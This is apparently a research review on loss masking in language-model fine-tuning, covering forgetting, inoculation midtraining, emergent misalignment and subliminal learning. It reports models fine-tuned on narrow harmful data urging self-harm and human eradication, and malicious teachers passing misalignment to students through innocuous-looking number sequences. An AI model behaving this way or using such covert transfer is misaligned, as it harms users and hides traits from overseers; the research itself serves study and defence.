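Completion-only loss trains a model to produce answers but not prompts. The effect is especially clear in diffusion language models, which write by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and so could in principle reconstruct a prompt from its answer. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual fine-tuning hides only answer tokens and therefore never trains this ability. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model whose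 fine-tuning hides prompt tokens too.

Training only on the answers still changes how the model processes the prompt and how well it predicts the prompt's tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues measured the change in prediction on training examples for three models. After completion-only training, the prompts were less probable, while the probability of the answers had hardly changed, except in Mistral. The tangent kernel describes this kind of side effect. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that the change makes models worse at understanding instructions, but they didn't test that separately, and a model may understand a question without predicting its wording well.

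*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes a pretraining method meant to let a model read high-risk text without learning to write it. One version masks the loss on high-risk tokens, so the model learns to write safe text after dangerous text without being directly trained to write the dangerous text.

In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used masked tokens with no content. They trained a small transformer on one kind of number sequence and then on another. In some runs, they put a pause token after every number in the second phase and left the pauses out of the loss. The model learned the second kind equally well with or without pauses, but its final loss on the first kind was about 1.5 with pauses and 6 without. The result held across eight seeds.

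This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because the runs without pauses also had different inputs. The pauses moved every supervised prediction to a new kind of position, which may have protected the old behavior. Kim and colleagues separated the effect of inserting pauses from the effect of masking them in another test, on a small Qwen3 model trained on synthetic math problems. They used a simple classifier to read the result of each reasoning step from the hidden state at the end of the step. It succeeded 28.2 percent of the time with masked pauses, 27.0 percent with supervised pauses and 13.3 percent without pauses. Most of the improvement therefore came from inserting the pauses, and masking them added only 1.2 percentage points.

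#### One masked token and a safer model

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found a much larger effect of masking. They wanted a model to learn useful things from partly harmful data without becoming harmful in general. Their method builds on inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behavior, but it uses a made-up token instead:

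1. Add a new "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model.
2. Train the model on documents in which AI systems behave badly in quarantine mode and well otherwise. Set the loss to zero wherever the quarantine token is the correct next token.
3. Train the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which contain the token.
4. Fine-tune it on 18,447 conversations with risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt.
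5. Test it without the token.

The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 21 percent of new advice questions and 17 percent of broader test questions. A model trained without the second step, but with the same system prompts in the fourth, did so for 49 and 41 percent.

O'Brien and colleagues then repeated the training without the mask, using the same data and settings. The later stages score only the assistant's answers, where the token never occurs, so the mask could make a difference only in the second step. Even there it affects few tokens, since the documents average about 590 tokens and need to contain the special token only once. The two models behaved equally well before they were fine-tuned on risky advice, but afterwards the masked model was markedly safer when tested without the token. It was also slightly more capable. Harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering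 in German, carried over about equally in both models.

O'Brien and colleagues don't know why the mask matters so much. They intended it to make the model condition on the token without learning to produce it. The gradient formula is consistent with that aim. Whenever another token is correct, training lowers the quarantine token's logit a little, and under the mask no loss term directly raises it again. A model that has learned to predict the token might also learn that quarantine mode can begin at any point in a text, and then behave that way without being told to. Nobody has tested this explanation. The comparison used only one pair of models, each fine-tuned on five stylistic versions of the advice. The method as a whole was also sensitive to its setup, with no consistent benefit in a 30-billion-parameter model and mixed results in one with 550 billion.

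The model was not directly trained to write the masked special token, but reading it still strongly affected what the model wrote next. When O'Brien and colleagues put the token back into the system prompt, misalignment rose to about the level of the model that had skipped the second step. Even a similar ordinary word, "quarantine", raised the share of misaligned answers to advice questions from 21 to 51 percent.

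## Which answer tokens make a model forget other skills?

Shi and colleagues found that leaving the prompt out of the loss doesn't protect a model's other skills, so several groups have looked for the cause of forgetting among the answer tokens. Most of them start from the model's own predictions, because the gradient is larger when the model gives the correct token a low probability.

### Masking surprising tokens

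The simplest rule masks answer tokens that the model gives a low probability. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) calls this selective token masking. Before training, the starting model processes each example once and gives every answer token a probability. A token's perplexity is one divided by that probability. The method masks every answer token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which is about a fifth to a quarter of them. In the sky example, "It" has a perplexity of 5 and "blue" has 2, so the method would mask "It" and keep "blue".

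The idea came from training models on their own writing. The reference solutions in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, had an average perplexity of 4.83 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Correct solutions that Llama had written averaged 1.16, and training on them did not harm its other skills. Training only on its incorrect solutions lowered its MBPP score but left most of its other skills intact. So familiar wording seemed to matter more than correct content for preserving the other skills.

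Wu and colleagues use two measures. Target improvement is the relative change on the task the model trains for:

target improvement = (score after − score before) / score before

Backward transfer is the average of the same fraction over the other tasks, so a negative value means forgetting. The main experiment used LoRA to train models on 374 MBPP problems. The other tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and database queries (BIRD). The table also includes two control masks that remove about the same number of tokens.

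| Tokens masked | Gemma 2 2B, other tasks | Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | Llama 3 8B, other tasks | Llama 3 8B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −21.8% | −34.7% | −2.2% |
| Most surprising | +0.4% | 0.0% | −0.2% | +3.2% |
| Random | −8.6% | −15.6% | −40.4% | −9.8% |
| Easiest | −7.9% | −18.7% | −33.0% | −14.7% |

Masking the surprising tokens prevented almost all of the forgetting in both models, but they learned little about MBPP. Gemma's score didn't change, and Llama's rose by 3.2 percent, or seven more solved problems out of 378. Training on MATH gives better evidence that a model can still learn with the mask. Gemma's score on that task rose from 28.1 to 30.3 percent with the mask and fell to 21.7 percent without it. The mask again prevented most of the forgetting.

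Gemma's average change was −38.2 percent, but its losses were uneven. Its GSM8K score fell from 58.5 to 19.3 percent and its BIRD score from 13.9 to 5.1, but it lost only three points on ARC-Challenge. Unmasked training slightly raised its score for following instructions, and it still refused almost 99 percent of harmful requests. Not every model forgets other skills. Unmasked training on MBPP improved the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the other tasks by 4.7 percent, compared with 2.6 percent with the mask.

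### Why a random mask helped Gemma

A random mask reduced Gemma's performance loss on other tasks from 38 to 9 percent, even though it removes only about a quarter of the surprising tokens. If those tokens caused forgetting in proportion to their number, the loss should have fallen only to about 29 percent. Masking the easiest tokens helped just as much as the random mask, although it should have had almost no effect because the error p − y is close to zero for those tokens.

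One possible explanation is that any mask makes it harder to memorize 374 examples. A more likely one is that the unmasked Gemma run was unstable, so many small changes to training would have improved it. Wu and colleagues report its target improvement as −15.5, −21.8 and −25.2 percent in three tables, although the settings appear to be the same. The Llama results also support this explanation, since neither control mask made much difference there. The Llama results are better evidence than the Gemma results that it matters which tokens the mask removes.

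For Gemma, masking only the 6 percent of tokens with a probability below 0.001 reduced the performance drop on other tasks to 2.9 percent, a better result than with a random mask four times as large. The MBPP score still fell by 11.4 percent, and it recovered fully only when the mask covered about a quarter of the tokens. Using the larger Gemma model to choose the tokens worked less well (−3.8 percent on other tasks), which suggests that the important tokens are those to which the model being trained assigns low probability.

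#### A different rule from pretraining

Selecting tokens by their loss is older than selective token masking, but an earlier method keeps many of the tokens that Wu and colleagues remove. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, wanted to make pretraining more efficient. They trained a reference model on high-quality text and gave each token in a larger corpus a score:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

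Rho-1 scores each token by its excess loss, which is its loss for the model in training minus its loss for a reference model, and trains only on the 60 or 70 percent of tokens with the highest scores. Suppose a token has a loss of 3 for the model in training and 1 for the reference model. Its excess loss of 2 suggests that the model could still learn it, so Rho-1 would probably keep it. Selective token masking would remove it because its perplexity, about 20, is too high. After continued pretraining on mathematical web pages, a 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1 percent on math benchmarks with Rho-1's selection and 21.6 percent without it.

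Wu and colleagues tried a related rule in fine-tuning. They trained Gemma on MATH normally, identified the tokens whose perplexity had fallen, and then trained a fresh copy on only those tokens. This masked 39 percent of the tokens, many more than their usual method does, but the model forgot more than with no mask. Its GSM8K score fell to 1.1 percent, compared with 19.0 after unmasked training and 55.4 with the surprising tokens masked. The result shows that a mask can increase forgetting while reducing the number of supervised tokens, but it isn't a fair test of Rho-1, whose reference model learns from better data.

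### Uncertainty and conflict

A model can give the correct token a low probability for two reasons. It may be unsure what comes next, or it may be confident that something else does. Entropy distinguishes them:

entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary

A model's entropy is high when it spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a correct token with low probability and low entropy a "confident conflict". For example, a model may give nearly all its probability to "ball" when the training answer has "truncated icosahedron". Masking the tokens that fell in the lowest 15 percent on both measures nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks.

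Diao and colleagues' full method, EAFT, replaces the mask with a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with entropy, so the model learns mostly from tokens it was unsure about. They trained three models on 19,000 worked math solutions written by a larger model and averaged the scores over three runs. The last two columns show the change in points on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and Chinese language understanding.

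| Model | Math before | Math, SFT | Math, EAFT | Other tests, SFT | Other tests, EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| GLM4 9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | −6.0 | −3.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model is the most useful case because it learned a lot and EAFT still cut its forgetting by two thirds. Diao and colleagues also tested DFT, which weights each token by its probability and so suppresses both kinds of surprising token. DFT caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT in two of the three models, and all three learned less math with it. Giving unlikely tokens less weight therefore doesn't reliably reduce forgetting by itself.

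Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the very large gradients from confident conflicts. But the gradient on the logits is not much larger for these tokens than for tokens where the model is uncertain; it differs more in direction. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. If another token has 0.97, the vector p − y has a length of about 1.4. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the length is about 1.0. In the first case, almost half of the push lowers a single token that the model strongly favors, while in the second that half is spread over 99 alternatives. Under the first-order rule, suppressing one strong prediction could affect every text in which that prediction is correct. This would explain why conflicts do more harm, though nobody has measured it directly.

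#### A method that masks the uncertain tokens

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, recommend nearly the opposite. Their method, EKSFT, masks the tokens with high entropy. It prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which works best when the model can still produce varied solutions. They argue that training the model to copy one solution at points where many continuations are possible reduces this variety.

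At each training step, EKSFT selects tokens as follows:

1. Compute the entropy of the model's prediction at every answer token in the batch.
2. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current prediction and that of a reference model, to measure how far training has already moved it.
3. Rank the tokens on each measure and take the top 20 percent of both lists.
4. Mask every token that is on at least one list.

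The lists overlap by half on average, so the mask covers about 27 percent of the tokens. Neither measure depends on which token is correct, so EKSFT masks a confident conflict only if the model's prediction there has drifted. The method also adds an entropy reward and a KL divergence penalty to the loss at the masked positions.

Liu, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 3,000 math problems and varied the share of tokens on each list. The results are for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three competition benchmarks, with one or 32 attempts per problem.

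| Share on each list | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 72.2% |
| 0.1 | 49.0% | 72.2% |
| 0.2 | 49.3% | 74.6% |
| 0.3 | 47.8% | 71.8% |
| 0.4 | 39.2% | 62.3% |

The best share is 0.2, but its lead is small, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. The large drop at 0.4 is much clearer. That mask covers at least 40 percent of the tokens and leaves the model only slightly better than before training, when it solved 35.8 percent of the problems in one attempt.

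The mask may not be the source of EKSFT's improvement. With the mask alone, without the two extra loss terms, the smaller model averaged 39.4 percent across all four benchmarks in one attempt, compared with 41.0 percent for ordinary SFT. The 8-billion-parameter model did better with the mask alone (41.3 percent) than with ordinary SFT (39.1 percent). A random mask did much worse than EKSFT, but it covered only 10 percent of the tokens, so the two masks weren't the same size.

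These results are compatible with those of Diao and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. EKSFT was tested mainly on mathematics, the subject of its training, so its results provide little evidence about whether a model forgets other skills. For someone who wants to preserve those skills, the evidence for masking conflicting tokens is more relevant than the evidence for masking uncertain ones.

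#### What a mask on unlikely tokens gives up

An unlikely token may be just what the developer wants the model to learn. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, make this objection to methods that filter out unlikely data or reduce its weight. Their alternative gives a token with probability q the weight

w = q · max(0, log(0.93 / 0.07) − log(q / (1 − q)))

This weight is highest at a probability of about 0.57. It falls to 36 percent of the maximum at 0.1 and 5 percent at 0.01, and it is zero above 0.93. The method therefore masks tokens to which the model already assigns a very high probability, trains most on those with a middling probability, and trains only a little on those with a low one.

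Sabbaghi and colleagues derived the rule by finding the token weights that give the most learning for a given shift in the model's predictions. They trained models on science questions with a range of learning rates and numbers of epochs. InfoSFT gave the best trade-off between the new task and older skills, ahead of both ordinary SFT and DFT. Comparing ranges of settings is more convincing than comparing two runs, since a model may forget less only because it learned less.

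### Masking selected sentences

Probability and entropy are indirect signs that a token will do harm. A developer who knows which unwanted habit the data would teach can target that habit directly with a mask. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, did this for models that carry out tasks such as shopping online. They put written instructions for the task, called a "skill", in the prompt and recorded the model's successful attempts. They then fine-tuned the same model on these attempts with the skill removed, so that it would learn to do the tasks without the instructions.

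The model also learned to cite instructions that were no longer in its prompt, with phrases such as "according to the skill". To prevent this, Liu, He and colleagues trained a small classifier to find sentences that cite the skill, then masked the loss on those sentences. The classifier uses the model's hidden states and the drop in each sentence's log-probability when the skill is removed from the prompt.

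They also tested a milder version that reduced the loss on these sentences by at most three quarters. The table shows the share of test attempts in which the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 cited guidance that wasn't there.

| Loss on the selected sentences | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (shopping) | ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.1% | 46.0% | 15.8% |
| Reduced | 12.4% | 28.4% | 5.3% |
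| Masked | 4.4% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

The masks covered only 0.08 to 1.21 percent of the answer tokens, and success on the tasks didn't change significantly. On WebShop, masking an equal number of random sentences left the rate at 49.4 percent. Each setting had one training run, but the gap between 3 and 49 percent is too large to attribute to chance.

Reducing the loss on a phrase probably works less well than masking it fully because the model still learns the phrase, only more slowly. The error p − y stays large until the phrase becomes likely, so training on even a quarter of the loss keeps making the phrase more likely over three epochs. A full mask removes this direct effect, though the model can still learn the habit from sentences the classifier missed.

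In this experiment, masking about one percent of the tokens nearly eliminated one unwanted behavior that would otherwise have appeared in almost half of the test attempts. The experiment did not test whether the model kept its other skills.

### Does a smaller update explain the effect?

Selective token masking might prevent forgetting simply because it changes the model less. Wu and colleagues measured the length of ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and found that the masked runs moved the weights far less. They also trained Llama on the unmasked MBPP solutions with standard methods that limit overfitting: dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), weight decay (pulling weights toward zero), and a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. All rows in the table are for Llama 3 8B.

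| Training on MBPP | Length of ΔW | Other tasks | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions, unmasked | 17.75 | −34.7% | −2.2% |
| Reference solutions, rephrased by Llama | 7.31 | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| Llama's own correct solutions | 6.53 | +3.1% | +1.6% |
| Unmasked, dropout 0.05 | 0.75 | −9.2% | −9.8% |
| Unmasked, dropout 0.3, weight decay 0.2 | 0.71 | −3.5% | −8.0% |
| Unmasked, dropout 0.3, weight decay 0.5 | 0.54 | −11.2% | +2.9% |
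| Unmasked, KL penalty | 0 | −0.2% | +2.2% |
| Surprising tokens masked | 0.55 | +1.9% | +3.1% |

The length of a model's update is a poor predictor of how much the model forgets. With updates of nearly equal length (0.54 and 0.55), the regularized model lost 11.2 percent on other tasks, while the masked model lost nothing. Training on Llama's own solutions moved the weights about twelve times as far as masked training and did no harm either. Gemma's update had a length of 5.78 with rephrased solutions and 5.69 with the original ones, but the model lost 3.2 percent on other tasks with the rephrased solutions and 38.2 percent with the originals.

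The model trained with a KL penalty is an exception to the claim that regularized models forget more, but its weights had hardly moved. It still solved five more MBPP problems than before training, so the masked model's gain of seven may not mean much. The update lengths are also hard to compare. A dropout of 0.05 is very mild, so it can hardly explain an update 24 times shorter than the ordinary run's. Wu and colleagues chose the regularized models from checkpoints saved at various points in training, so differences in training time may explain part of the gap.

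A stronger objection is that lowering the learning rate prevented most of the forgetting in these experiments without any mask. With unmasked training at the usual rate of 0.00002, Llama's performance on other tasks fell by 34.7 percent. At 0.0000001, a two-hundredth of that rate, it fell by 1.6 percent, and the MBPP score rose by 1.3 percent. For Gemma, the same reduction in rate shrank the drop from 38.2 to 4.7 percent. The unmasked runs at the usual rate were therefore a weak baseline.

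However, masking does more than imitate a low learning rate. When Wu and colleagues raised the rate to 0.0001, five times the usual value, the masked Llama model still lost nothing on the other tasks, although its MBPP score fell by 3.6 percent. But their sweep lacks an unmasked run that learned a lot, since none improved on MBPP by more than 1.3 percent. Diao and colleagues partly fill this gap with a 32-billion-parameter model, which gained almost as much in math with EAFT as with ordinary SFT and forgot much less.

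Some forgetting may come from tokens that no answer contains. Training only ever pushes their logits down, slightly at each supervised position, and Adam enlarges these consistent pushes. By freezing the output vectors of rare and absent tokens during training, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces 31 to 51 percent of forgetting in five settings to those vectors. A loss mask can't single out the absent tokens, because they have no positions in the text. This mechanism probably doesn't explain the LoRA results above, since LoRA usually leaves the output matrix frozen.

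A small update is one way to protect a model's other skills, because a model whose weights barely change can't forget much. When the weights change more, what the update changes matters more than its size. The answer tokens most likely to cause forgetting are those where the model confidently predicted something else. Masking them can preserve other skills with little harm to the new one, unless those tokens are what the developer wants to teach.

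## Can a small share of the tokens carry a broad change in behavior?

The masks in the previous section protected skills that a model already had. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also give a model new behavior in situations far from that subject. Researchers have studied two such effects token by token to find out which parts of the training text cause them and whether masking those parts prevents them.

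Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Most of the broader harm did not occur when the same insecure code appeared in a harmless educational context, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. Turner and colleagues later produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, and many experiments now use their datasets.

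In 2025, Cloud and colleagues first showed subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on these numbers, a student model preferred owls too, although a filter had removed any reference to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though it can also occur when they come from different models if the teacher's prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

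### Scoring the tokens in bad medical advice

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez looked for the tokens behind emergent misalignment. They started with a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that had already learned from 7,049 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers. Because the training used LoRA, a program can add any fraction λ of the weight update to the original weights:

weights = original weights + λ · ΔW

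They ran the training examples through the model with λ set to 0, 0.25 and 1, and recorded the log-probability of every answer token. A token's score is the difference that the full update makes:

score = log p(token) at λ = 1 − log p(token) at λ = 0

For example, if the update raises the probability of "completely" from 0.02 to 0.20, the score is 2.30. If it raises the probability of "blood" from 0.50 to 0.55, the score is 0.10. The method needs no backward pass. The run at λ = 0.25 approximates the slope at the original weights, which is the inner product of the token's gradient and the whole update. Rankings based on this slope agreed well with the main ranking (a correlation of 0.81). Both scores measure how well a token fits what the model learned overall, not what would have happened if training had left the token out.

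The scores were uneven. The top 1 percent of the 409,330 answer tokens held 9.6 percent of the total positive score, the top 5 percent held 32 percent, and the top 10 percent held half. In a Qwen model trained on the same data, the top 5 percent held 31 percent.

Few of the high-scoring tokens were medical terms. In Llama, medical vocabulary made up 2.9 percent of the text but received 0.44 percent of the score within the top 1 percent of tokens. Words that make advice sound certain or a danger sound small, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe", "unnecessary" and "just", made up 5.3 percent of the text and received 12.9 percent of that score. Masud and Parvez suggest that emergent misalignment may depend less on the wrong content than on how confidently the answers state it.

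However, rare words could produce the same pattern, because a token with a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 in log-probability, while one that starts at 0.001 can gain almost 7. To check, Masud and Parvez sorted the tokens into five groups by how surprising the original model found them, and compared tokens only within each group. In Llama, the confident words were still overrepresented in all five groups, typically by a factor of 1.9. In Qwen, the typical factor fell to 1.1, and to 0.8, a slight underrepresentation, when they instead subtracted each answer's average score within these groups. Only the Llama results therefore support the explanation based on overconfident wording.

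### Masking the high-scoring tokens

Masud and Parvez then tested the ranking by training two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, on 6,849 of the medical examples. They trained each model once with all answer tokens supervised, once with the top-scoring 40 percent masked and once with a random 40 percent masked. Each trained model answered eight questions unrelated to medicine, 100 times per question. An answer counted as misaligned if GPT-4o rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence at 50 or more.

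| Training | Llama, misaligned answers | Llama, coherence | Qwen, misaligned answers | Qwen, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 87.9 | 0.0% | 89.4 |
| All answer tokens | 8.6% | 73.8 | 4.5% | 71.3 |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 75.2 | 6.4% | 71.9 |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 87.4 | 0.1% | 91.6 |

Masking the top-scoring tokens reduced the Llama student's misaligned answers from 69 to 3 out of 800, and the Qwen student's from 36 to 1. A random mask of the same size did not help. The choice of tokens clearly mattered, even though each condition had only one training run and the students were small.

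The experiment doesn't establish that 5 percent of the tokens cause the effect. The mask covered 40 percent of the tokens, which must hold at least two thirds of the total score, and Masud and Parvez did not try smaller masks. The mask also removed more of the loss than the random mask did, because high-scoring tokens tend to be surprising (a correlation of 0.68). It therefore overlaps with the masks that cover surprising tokens and reduce forgetting. A control mask with equally surprising tokens would show whether choosing tokens by score has any effect beyond choosing surprising ones, but nobody has tested one.

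It is also unclear whether the masked students learned the bad medical advice at all. On 200 wrong answers held out from training, the Llama student had a perplexity of 12.5 with the top mask and 6.3 with no mask. Perplexity on confident words was 3.7 times as high with the top mask as with the random mask, but on medical words it was only 1.3 times as high. Masud and Parvez take this as a sign that the student still absorbed the medical content. But a model can predict the word "blood" well without having learned any wrong advice, and their comparison doesn't include the untrained student's perplexity. They also didn't ask the students any medical questions.

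A student that learns less from harmful data will usually be less harmful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4 on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment grew as the loss on the training data fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule on the financial advice, but no run learned the advice equally well while being much less misaligned in general. The random mask doesn't rule out reduced learning as an explanation for the *TAME* results, because the student with that mask predicted the wrong answers almost as well as the unmasked one.

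### Divergence tokens in number sequences

Subliminal learning offers a cleaner test of which tokens matter, because the training data are number sequences, which contain no wrong advice or confident wording. Schrodi and colleagues gave several teacher models different favorite animals and had each one always write its most probable next token. The resulting datasets differed at only a small share of positions, which the researchers call divergence tokens.

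For instance, after "145, 267," a teacher that likes dogs might write 389, while teachers that like cats or lions would write 391. The number 389 is then a divergence token. If every teacher would write a comma next, the comma can't be used to tell which of them wrote the text. Schrodi and colleagues found that masking the divergence tokens largely prevented the transfer, while training only on those tokens preserved it.

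Finding divergence tokens requires extra teachers with other preferences, and a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for may not have them. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested whether token attribution could replace them. Token attribution estimates how much each training token contributed to a particular behavior. Their best method, EK-FAC, compares two gradients, one from the training token and one from an answer that names the animal:

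influence = (gradient of the token's loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the answer's loss)

Without H⁻¹, this would be the tangent kernel between the two predictions. The matrix H adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The exact matrix is far too large to compute, so EK-FAC approximates it.

Weckbecker and colleagues tested three animals on each of three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained students with different shares of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens masked, then asked each student 200 times for its favorite animal. Every result is an average over ten training runs. For Qwen2.5 3B and dogs, training on the top 10 percent of tokens produced as strong a preference as training on all of them. When they selected whole sequences instead, they needed the top 30 percent to match the full effect.

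The same method worked much less well for elephants. Students trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens differed less, and the results overlapped for some mask sizes. Both animals had about the same share of divergence tokens, so a more scattered signal probably doesn't explain the difference. It seems more likely that the ranking missed the right tokens. Across all models and animals, divergence tokens were the best guide overall, and EK-FAC was the most consistent of the gradient methods. Two simpler methods, based on the angle between the gradients, had no significant effect in more than a third of the tests.

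In the dog experiment, about 10 percent of the tokens were divergence tokens, and the top 10 percent of tokens by EK-FAC score contained only a fifth of them. Those top-scoring tokens were still enough to reproduce the whole effect, and Weckbecker and colleagues attribute most of EK-FAC's performance to the divergence tokens it selects. If a fifth of the divergence tokens can produce the full preference, a mask that misses a fifth of them may leave much of that preference in place.

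#### How the signal adds up

A related measurement doesn't depend on which token a teacher would rank first. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, define the preference gap of a response as

gap = log p(response | biased prompt) − average log p(response | neutral prompts)

The biased prompt gives the model the trait, for example by telling it to love owls. The gap is a response's log-probability with this prompt minus its log-probability without it. Since a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each token has its own gap. Individual gaps can be negative, but the average gap of responses written under a biased prompt cannot be negative, because it equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences.

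In sequences from an owl-loving teacher, the five tokens with the largest gaps accounted for 67 percent of the sum of the gaps' absolute values, compared with 71 percent in sequences from a teacher with a malicious system prompt. Responses averaged roughly 40 tokens. If the gaps were random draws from a normal distribution, five tokens out of 40 would account for only about 30 percent, so the gaps are much more concentrated than chance would make them. This may be partly because many tokens in a list of numbers, such as commas, are predictable under any prompt.

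The results with the malicious teacher also link subliminal learning to emergent misalignment. After training on the teacher's numbers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.5 percent of the time, up from zero. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so only 0.6 percent of the time, so a concentrated signal in the data doesn't guarantee a change in behavior. Liu, Dong and colleagues also divided the Qwen data into six equal groups by preference gap per token. Students trained on the group with the largest gaps gave misaligned answers 36 percent of the time, compared with zero for students trained on the group with the smallest gaps.

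An example's gap was a poor predictor of the change caused by one training step on it, with a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.27. Over 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the accumulated change was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over groups raises correlations by removing noise, but the result also fits many small changes in the same direction adding up while the rest cancel out.

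Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, identified what accumulates as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. They calculated the teacher's vector by subtracting its average hidden state under a neutral prompt from its average under a prompt such as "You love cats." They calculated the student's vector by subtracting the original model's average hidden state from the fine-tuned model's. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it express the trait more often. Replacing the component of the student's hidden state along that vector with the original model's value removed more than half of the trait.

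A constant vector of this kind can explain how training on numbers affects answers about animals. The vector slightly changes the teacher's choice of numbers, and the student can imitate those choices by learning a similar vector, which also affects its answers about animals. In a test with 16 animals, four had vectors that could not change the original model's preference, and preferences for those four did not transfer to the student either.

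The effect also depends on the training method. In three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, Blank and colleagues obtained subliminal learning only with LoRA and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Full fine-tuning did not produce it, and neither did plain SGD, in which a few very large gradients outweighed the small, steady push along the vector. They mention that other researchers did get it with SGD, but they could not reproduce that result. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the preference weakened or disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training, so the transfer from numbers to animals can depend on an unrelated detail of the context.

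### Concentrated signals and confined effects

The number of tokens responsible for a change in behavior is independent of how large the change is or how easy it is to contain. As a made-up example, suppose an answer about blood donation has four supervised tokens. The table shows how much training on each token raises the log-probability of a harmful reply to three other questions.

| Supervised token | Question about medicine | Question about money | Question about boredom |
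|---|---|---|---|
| completely | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| safe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| blood | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| the | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Two tokens account for 95 percent of the table's total, so the signal is concentrated. But its effect is broad, since harmful replies become more likely on all three questions. A signal could also be spread out and have a narrow effect, if every token of a long answer contributed a little to one behavior and nothing to any other.

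A loss mask removes rows from this table. Masking "completely" and "safe" would eliminate the harm on money and boredom, but it would also remove nine tenths of the change on medicine. A mask can keep the trained behavior and remove the other changes only if different tokens are responsible for each. Number sequences may come close to meeting this condition, since a student can learn the format from the tokens on which all teachers agree. *TAME* measured only harm outside medicine, so whether bad medical advice meets the condition is unknown.

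### Why the change reaches unrelated prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of harmful behavior is predictable from how the model represents prompts before fine-tuning. They tested this in five steps:

1. Collect 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, keeping only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way.
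2. Record the original model's hidden states for these prompts and for the prompts in the fine-tuning data.
3. Average the states from the fine-tuning data, and measure each test prompt's distance from this average as one minus the cosine similarity.
4. Fine-tune the model, have it answer the test prompts, and have GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.
5. Sort the prompts by distance, divide them into groups of at most 20, and compare distance with average harmfulness.

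The closer a group of prompts was to the training data, the more harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. It was only −0.07 in the original models, so the pattern came mostly from fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment reaches other subjects, but it gets weaker with distance from the training data.

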